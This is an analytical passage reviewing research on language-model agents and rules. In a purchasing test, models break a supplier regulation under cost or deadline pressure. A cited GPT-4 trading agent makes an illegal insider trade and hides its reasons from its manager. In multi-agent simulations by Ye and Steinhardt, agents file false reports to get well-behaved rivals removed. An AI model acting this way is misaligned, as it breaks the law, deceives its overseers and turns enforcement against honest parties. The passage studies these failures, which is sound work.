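The result matters for valued optimization norms, under which it is already hard to tell a fine from a price. If a designer tells models the whole schedule of penalties, some may treat the small ones as prices. The test used a single fine for a single offence, so it does not show how models respond to penalties that rise with the size of a breach.

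Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures include cases where the regulation was not mandatory, so the corresponding non-compliance rates overstate how often the models broke a binding rule.

Strengthening the objective had a larger effect than changing the fine. When the company's board ordered its staff to put cost first, five models chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time under the neutral wording, whatever the fine. Urgency had an even larger effect. When an employee mentioned a deadline, every model chose a certified supplier at most 9% of the time under the neutral wording with a small fine. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what users ask restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

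The models therefore often relaxed the wrong norm. They usually did so openly, mentioning the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified. In an earlier test that these researchers cite, a GPT-4 trading agent under pressure to perform made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from its manager.

The purchasing test also comes close to measuring compliance with an optimization norm. Okamoto and colleagues count either certified supplier as compliant, but GreenMark costs $600 more than EcoSupply and takes a day longer. A model that chose GreenMark would obey the law but fail to minimize costs within it. Counting those choices would show whether models optimize within a rule, in addition to whether they follow it.

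### Agents that report each other

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulations in which competing language-model agents can report one another. In the first, marketing agents write posts to win votes from simulated users. In the second, rival chatbots answer the same request and users pick the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake where the stock recovers only if they leave enough fish. Each agent has a quantity to maximize and a set of rules to respect, such as a ban on deceptive product claims.

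Half the agents in each simulation were likely to misbehave. Some had been told to win at all costs. Others had received extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, which were unrelated to the simulations. Those agents broke the rules more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code.

The badly trained marketing agents and chatbots also abused the reporting system, which at first removed any agent that was reported. They filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was self-interest, because a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone, whereas a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any rival.

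This differs from gaming a task measure because the agents raised their own scores by using the enforcement of one norm against competitors who had complied with it. An optimization norm could make this easier, because an accuser can nearly always name a better option the accused could have taken.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the original system with four others:

- **Checked:** a small language model checks each report and removes the target only if it confirms the violation.
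- **Backfire:** the same check applies, but a rejected report leads to the removal of the agent that made it.
- **RepVote:** each report counts in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and a check takes place only when the reports against an agent add up to at least 2/3.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

An agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has these reputations:

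- RepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)
- EscRepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The constant k sets how much larger the penalty for a false report is than the reward for a confirmed one. With k = 3, the two systems differ greatly in how they treat an agent that mixes true and false reports.

| Record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 confirmed, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
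| 10 confirmed, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The agent in the last row can still trigger a check with two reports against the same target under RepVote, but it needs ten under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how much more readily it removed rule-breakers than well-behaved agents, where removing agents at random would score 1. Among marketing agents with the bad training, the original system scored 1.33, Checked 1.89 and EscRepVote 2.76. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Backfire did best when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reports, but among chatbots with the bad training it scored 0.72, worse than random.

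The comparison gives some support to graded sanctions. Backfire removes an honest agent for one mistaken report, while EscRepVote slightly reduces the agent's influence and reserves heavy penalties for repeated false reports. However, EscRepVote grades sanctions by an agent's record, not by how far a single act fell short of the best one available.

The penalty for breaking the rules themselves was still all-or-nothing. The program that judged violations gave scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.5 marked an uncertain judgment rather than a moderate violation. A company that slightly overfished and one that emptied the lake could therefore receive the same score, although the simulation recorded how many fish each had taken.
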